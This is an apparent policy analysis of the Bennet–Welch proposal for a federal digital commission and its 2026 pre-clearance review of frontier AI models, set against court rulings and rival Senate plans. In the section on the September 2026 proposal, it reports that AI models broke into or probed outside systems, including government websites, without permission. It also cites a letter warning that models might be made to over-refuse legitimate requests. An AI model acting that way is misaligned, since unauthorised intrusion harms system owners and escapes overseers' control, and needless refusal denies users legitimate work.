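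Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, told The Spectator that the 2022 bill would bring "policy ping pong" to every controversial issue on the internet. His example was net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The FCC adopted strong rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 after the presidency changed hands and restored them in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025. Bennet's Commission would have had the same partisan structure as the FCC, with up to three of its five members from the president's party. If its rules had been easy to adapt, they would probably have been easy to reverse too.

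Other free-market critics criticised licensing in general. In R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, Chilson and Adam Thierer opposed making AI developers seek approval before release. The institute's comments to the Commerce Department, excerpted in its *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'*, said such a system would treat new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent" and delay their benefits. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* called it "a terrible idea" that would slow innovation without reducing the risks much. These objections don't apply to S. 1671, which had no licences, but they do apply to the pre-release review that Bennet and Welch added in 2026.

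Supporters of licensing often cite medicine and nuclear power. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, pointed out in *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* that licences are common in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. It cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance.

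Drug regulation shows that a government can demand evidence before a product goes on sale and still have a large, inventive industry, but regulators may not know what evidence to demand for AI. A drug maker tests a medicine against a particular disease, while a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Inspectors can visit a nuclear reactor because it is a large, fixed plant. They could also visit the data centres that train frontier models, but once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them.

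Garcia replied that regulation can help innovation by protecting competition, and that an expert agency can decline to regulate where a rule would do harm. S. 1671 lends this some support, since it exempts small platforms, requires the Commission to consider a company's size and allows companies to ask for relief from a rule. A small company would still have to find out whether it was exempt, and its larger rivals could better afford the lawyers. A requirement to weigh costs and benefits would have met one of Lenard's complaints but slowed rulemaking.

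By 2025 much of this debate had turned to the states. Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, addressed a House hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discussed another senator's plan for frontier AI in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* (October 2026). He accepted that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, provided that it preempted state laws, a condition S. 1671 would not have met.

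### Would the companies write their own rules?

Chilson also argued that the 2022 bill would invite regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates. He said it would declare some platforms too big to fail and then ask them to help write the rules. He predicted an internet "comfortable for the big incumbents and indifferent at best to everyone else".

He was referring to the Code Council, on which platforms would hold six of the 18 seats in both versions of the bill. If a draft needed a simple majority of ten votes, the platforms would have to win over at least four other members. The conflict-of-interest rules, the public meetings and the Commission's power to reject a draft are decent safeguards against companies outvoting everyone else, but they do less to address the platforms' advantage in expertise. The platforms would know their own systems best, and the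 other members might have to rely on them to learn what was technically possible. The rate bureaus in Lenard's trucking example show what can happen when a regulator lets an industry draft its own terms.

Altman's support for licensing raised the same suspicion, because a leading company can afford to comply and licences may keep out rivals. Garcia took the companies' attitude as a good sign. He wrote that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would "warmly" welcome a regulator with authority over AI, citing a Google statement that AI was "too important not to regulate". In the same consultation, however, Google rejected a "Department of AI", so the largest companies did not agree on a plan.

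Altman's motives are hard to know, so the details of a proposal are a better guide to whether it would protect OpenAI from competition. He wanted lighter rules for smaller companies and open-source projects, which would reduce the harm to rivals, but his proposal would still have let the leading firms influence the tests through their advice. S. 1671 would have done little to protect OpenAI because it did not require newcomers to get licences.

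Google's 2026 plan carries a greater risk of capture than the Code Council. The industry would fund the regulator and have representatives on its board. Companies could respond to audit findings before the auditors finished their reports, which would then stay confidential. Google argues that such a body could pay market salaries and so attract experts whom a government agency would struggle to hire. That is a real advantage, and the supervising agency would keep a veto, but outsiders would find it hard to judge the quality of the audits.

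### Government control of speech

Conservative critics feared the Commission would censor the internet. The Blaze's *Democratic Sens. Bennet and Welch seek to create new federal agency* attacked the 2023 bill and quoted its references to "disinformation and hate speech" and to platforms "radicalizing individuals to violence". It warned that commissioners who disliked how Elon Musk ran Twitter could designate the company systemically important and impose rules on it. Harmeet Dhillon, a Republican lawyer, called the bill unconstitutional.

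The phrases The Blaze quoted describe the problems the bill was meant to address. They do not require platforms to remove anything, and none of the Commission's seven purposes mentions disinformation. One purpose, a marketplace of ideas with a diversity of views, would give a platform grounds to resist pressure to silence one side. The Blaze also wrote that President Biden would appoint all five commissioners, without mentioning that no more than three could belong to one party.

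But the critics had a point about indirect pressure. The Commission could have required the largest platforms to publish assessments of the harm from content they distribute and of their efforts to reduce it. If a company expects its assessment to be read by a regulator that can impose large fines, it has a reason to remove lawful posts the regulator might dislike. Some supporters hoped the bill would affect speech. The Blaze quoted Nancy Watzman, an adviser to the Colorado Media Project, complaining that misinformation about elections and public health was "polluting our online spaces". The 2023 bill also covered AI-generated content, so the same pressure could have affected chatbots' answers.

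The FCC is a poor model on this point. It has long had some power over what broadcasters air, which courts accepted largely because radio frequencies are scarce. The internet does not have that limit, and in 1997 the Supreme Court declined to apply the broadcasting precedents to it. A court would probably have struck down a direct order to remove lawful opinions. Informal pressure is harder to challenge, and Congress could have reduced it by forbidding the proposed commission to penalise a platform for carrying lawful speech.

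### One agency for platforms and AI models

The sponsors treated AI as the next stage of a problem that began with social media. "This can't just be about AI," Bennet said at the Brookings panel. The January 2024 letter argued that the companies that had profited from social media would profit from AI too. Garcia agreed that large platforms' data and cloud computing businesses gave them an advantage in AI, but he called a platform regulator and an AI regulator distinct proposals. He saw some sense in combining them.

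Google's 2026 paper, which does not discuss Bennet's bill, more firmly separates the national security risks of frontier models from the social and economic effects of widely used AI, and argues that they need "different regulatory regimes". On that view, a rule to protect children who talk to chatbots belongs in a different system from a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon. The two kinds of work also require different expertise, since an economist who knows how to open a social network to its rivals may not know how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge.

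A single agency could still regulate both platforms and AI models. The FDA oversees food and medicines through separate centres, and a digital commission could have a division for each. It could then deal with a company like Google or Meta as a whole. But the five commissioners would have to divide their attention and budget, and a scandal over children's safety could easily crowd out slower work on model testing.

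S. 1671 had not solved this problem, because its conditions for close supervision suited Facebook and had little to do with a model's capabilities. In September 2023 Bennet told NBC that the country needed guardrails to stop people using AI to build nuclear weapons or create deadly pathogens, but his bill mentioned neither danger.

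## From death in committee to the September 2026 proposal

S. 1671 got no further than its predecessor. LegiScan lists one action on it, its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 18 May 2023, and no sponsors besides Bennet and Welch. The bill died when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

The best-documented reason the bill died in committee is Republican reluctance to create an agency, though Axios noted in May 2023 that other ideas in the bill, such as regulating AI and making social media safer for children, appealed to both parties. Schumer, the Democratic leader, was cautious too. After his first AI forum that September, he said there was support in the room for an agency but had not fully backed one himself, according to Axios' *Bennet pitches his AI agency* (2023).

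Democrats had a majority on the Commerce Committee and could have sent the bill to the floor without a Republican vote, so Republican reluctance only partly explains why it stalled there. Democrats probably saw little point in advancing it, since it would then have needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and a majority in a Republican House. Supporters of a commission had also divided their effort between two bills. The January 2024 letter to Schumer, which Bennet's office published as *Bennet, Graham, Warren, Welch Urge Leader Schumer to Establish New Agency* (2024), promoted both S. 1671 and the Warren–Graham bill. The letter showed some bipartisan support but gave Schumer no single text to put to a vote.

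### What the Supreme Court changed

Two Supreme Court rulings have since weakened the kind of agency Bennet and Welch proposed. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, on 28 June 2024, the Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent. Under *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read the law differently. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still give weight to the agency's expertise.

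The end of *Chevron* deference would have hurt the Commission because S. 1671 was so loosely drafted. Under *Chevron*, the Commission could have read the "and" in the definition of a digital platform as "or", and a court might well have let it regulate a one-to-one chatbot. After *Loper Bright*, the chatbot company could ask a judge to interpret the definition without deferring to the Commission. It could do the same if the Commission tried to derive a testing requirement from the word "safe". The sponsors had used broad wording to keep the law from going out of date, which is a riskier strategy when judges decide what that wording covers.

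Congress can still expressly leave a definition to an agency. A court then mainly checks that the agency stayed within its limits and acted reasonably. S. 1671 did this for "significant nationwide economic, social or political impacts", which the Commission would have defined by rule. A new bill could do the same for "frontier model", since Congress would struggle to write a definition that lasted more than a year or two.

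The other ruling concerns who controls the commissioners. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he cited none of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, issued on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that restriction by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal.

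Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercises it by writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies in federal court. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor called the decision "egregiously wrong" and argued that it broke with 140 years of practice, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* (2026). On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court left the Federal Reserve's protections in place because of its unusual history as a central bank, which a digital regulator would lack.

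S. 1671 would have let the Commission write rules, order companies to pay restitution and go to court to enforce its orders, so the Court's reasoning would almost certainly cover it. The bill did not restrict the dismissal of commissioners, so there was no restriction for a court to strike down. But judges had sometimes assumed that commissioners were protected from dismissal even where the statute was silent, as with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a new agency can no longer rely on that assumption. The limit of three members per party would not stop a president from firing the two members of the other party and leaving their seats empty.

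Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, took up this problem twelve days before Bennet and Welch released their new proposal. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, called for a five-member body to regulate AI, because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives than a single administrator. He saw a good argument for making it independent but thought it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress could do so. He suggested that the president might instead publicly agree to dismiss members only for cause. He admitted that nobody could enforce this promise. A president with a strong reason to fire a commissioner would also have a strong reason to break it.

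Congress could also require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to agree, before an agency can act, as the Congressional Research Service suggests in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). If the Commission needed four votes out of five, the president's three appointees would have to persuade at least one member from the other party. This would make it harder for a president to misuse the Commission, but it would also make the Commission easier to paralyse, because the president could still fire both members from the other party and the remaining three could not act.

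A Commission that could not vote would keep every new frontier AI model off the market if release required its approval, but would block none if developers could release models unless it objected. A president who wanted no regulation would welcome the objection rule, while one who wanted leverage over the companies might prefer the approval requirement.

Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, also asked whether Congress would have given agencies like the FTC so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. He suggested that courts might reconsider such broad grants of power. If Congress created a digital commission now, it would at least know that presidents would control it.

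### The proposal of 23 September 2026

Bennet and Welch released their new version during an alarming month for AI policy. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that its work was "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including, in OpenAI's case, American and Australian government websites. Two days after the senators' release, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

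Bennet's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the plan as a way to "Prevent Catastrophic AI Risk, Regulate Big Tech". A Federal Digital Commission would review frontier models in a process called pre-clearance and could pause the release of a model that lacked the necessary safeguards. It could also impose civil penalties of up to 15 percent of a firm's global revenue in the previous year.

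It is unclear whether the senators filed a numbered bill. Bennet's office said they had released a "proposal", while Keith (2026) reported in *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create 'Digital FCC'* that they had reintroduced legislation in the Senate. Keith used the 2023 bill's name for the agency and described its work as consumer protection, competition and the public interest, which suggests that the platform rules remain alongside the new powers over models.

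Pre-clearance is the largest change since 2023, because S. 1671 required neither a licence nor a test before release. If a model's abilities trigger review, the requirement could cover a chatbot that nobody uses socially, or a model from a laboratory with no customers. Pre-clearance is also a break from Wheeler and his colleagues, who ruled out prior approval in 2020.

The case for this change is strong where a release is irreversible. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help someone make a pathogen, the government cannot recall the copies, and a large fine a year later will not undo the harm. The power to pause a release lets the Commission act before copies spread. A pause is also milder than a ban, because the developer can add safeguards and try again.

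The 2026 proposal keeps the 15 percent ceiling on fines from S. 1671 but may apply it to a larger share of a company's revenue. In a large group, S. 1671 counted only the revenue of the separable unit that ran the platform, whereas the 2026 announcement refers to a firm's revenue. If the legal text follows that wording, the cap for a chatbot unit with $10 billion in revenue, inside a group with $300 billion, would rise from $1.5 billion to as much as $45 billion. That would make it much harder for a company like Google to treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

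A review before release would still come too late for some of the dangers that alarmed people that month. Companies' models reached outside systems during testing, and one of Anthropic's incidents happened in a cybersecurity evaluation. Such accidents could happen before a developer had asked for clearance. The licence Altman proposed in 2023 went further because it also covered development.

Free-market groups had objected to mandatory reviews before Bennet and Welch proposed theirs. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, feared that officials would use such reviews to interfere with models' output, for instance by demanding that developers "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". It warned of "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions" and preferred the voluntary tests that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already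 runs. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models before release.

*Slaughter* makes this objection more serious, because a president who can dismiss the reviewers can more easily put political pressure on a review. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting reviews to named dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and requiring the Commission to give written reasons that a court can check. Voluntary testing only partly avoids the problem, since a company that depends on government contracts may not feel free to refuse.

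### Rival plans

The bipartisan draft that emerged in September would give the government a similar power without Bennet's commission. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, is negotiating it with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, which S. 1671 left largely intact.

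The negotiators had not settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. Even so, the talks show that leading Republicans will at least consider letting the government stop a release. That supports Bennet's case for pre-release review, but the Commerce Department already has AI safety researchers who could do the work, which weakens his case for a new agency. Semafor reported that the draft was the only option with a chance of passing before 2027.

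Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and its chair when S. 1671 died there, published her own framework in October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles to guide legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI* that the plan would impose new rules on safety, testing and disclosure. Londoño, who wanted any such law to preempt state rules, called a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

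On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have proposed a Department of AI. A department normally has one head, whom the president can dismiss, so *Slaughter* would weaken this design less than it would a commission meant to be independent. But a department would lack the bipartisan membership that might restrain a president. Semafor reported during the September talks that Sanders was preparing a stricter bill than the bipartisan draft.

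Another plan, for an AI Safety Board, faced opposition in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Fast-tracking usually requires every senator's consent, so a failed attempt is weak evidence of how a full vote would go.

The administration has meanwhile built its own review process. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, took this as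 a sign that the whole industry had taken the export controls as a warning.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…*, argues that the framework is in practice a licensing system. Because the administration has not published it, outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether participating companies may share those models with other governments. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, had reported in August that many details were confidential. The same month, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Sen. Schiff's office, 2026) called the framework a "black-box" process. It warned that developers might make their models refuse too many legitimate requests to satisfy the government, and that customers who feared losing access might switch to Chinese models.

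The best argument for a commission after *Slaughter* is probably that, even if a president controlled its members, it would still have to propose its rules in public, answer comments and defend its decisions in court. The government already influences which models Americans can use, with far fewer of these checks. But a statute could require the same openness of the Commerce Department, so the argument supports putting the process into law more than it supports creating a new agency.

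On 29 September, six days after Bennet and Welch released their proposal, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on frontier model safety. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The accord could expose problems that a company's own staff had missed, but it would not give a public body the power to pause a release, as Bennet's proposal would.

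### Prospects in the next Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse. Democrats did well in the November elections, which many have called a "blue tidal wave", according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm expects more congressional oversight and advises AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new year. A majority can open investigations without the president's agreement, so investigations are likely to come sooner than a new regulator.

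Legislation will be harder. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, hopes for more attention to consumer protection and access to technology once Democrats take the majority in January. Even if Congress agreed on standards, it would still have to decide who should enforce them. A bill to create a commission would face the filibuster in the Senate and a possible veto from Trump, who pledged in September not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Democrats would also have to accept that Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, would nominate the first commissioners and could fire them.

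Some people still advocate regulating platforms and AI through one agency. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) urged Congress on 2 December to create a new expert agency. They compare technology law to software that engineers have patched for years without fixing its underlying problems. Developers train AI models on data from the web and social media, run them on cloud services and offer them through search engines and app stores, and Congress never dealt with the problems in those markets. Their argument is most persuasive on competition and privacy, where the same few companies control much of what AI depends on. It is less relevant to testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge, which the government could do without first fixing the rest of technology law.

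The proposal may also need new advocates in the Senate. In June, Bloomberg Government's *Senate's Tech Policy Heavyweights Eye Exit, Signaling New Era* (2026) listed Klobuchar among several technology industry critics expected to leave the chamber. Bennet's campaign for governor of Colorado put his own role in doubt, because he would have to give up his Senate seat if he won. Reviving the bill would then fall to Welch, whose term runs until January 2029.
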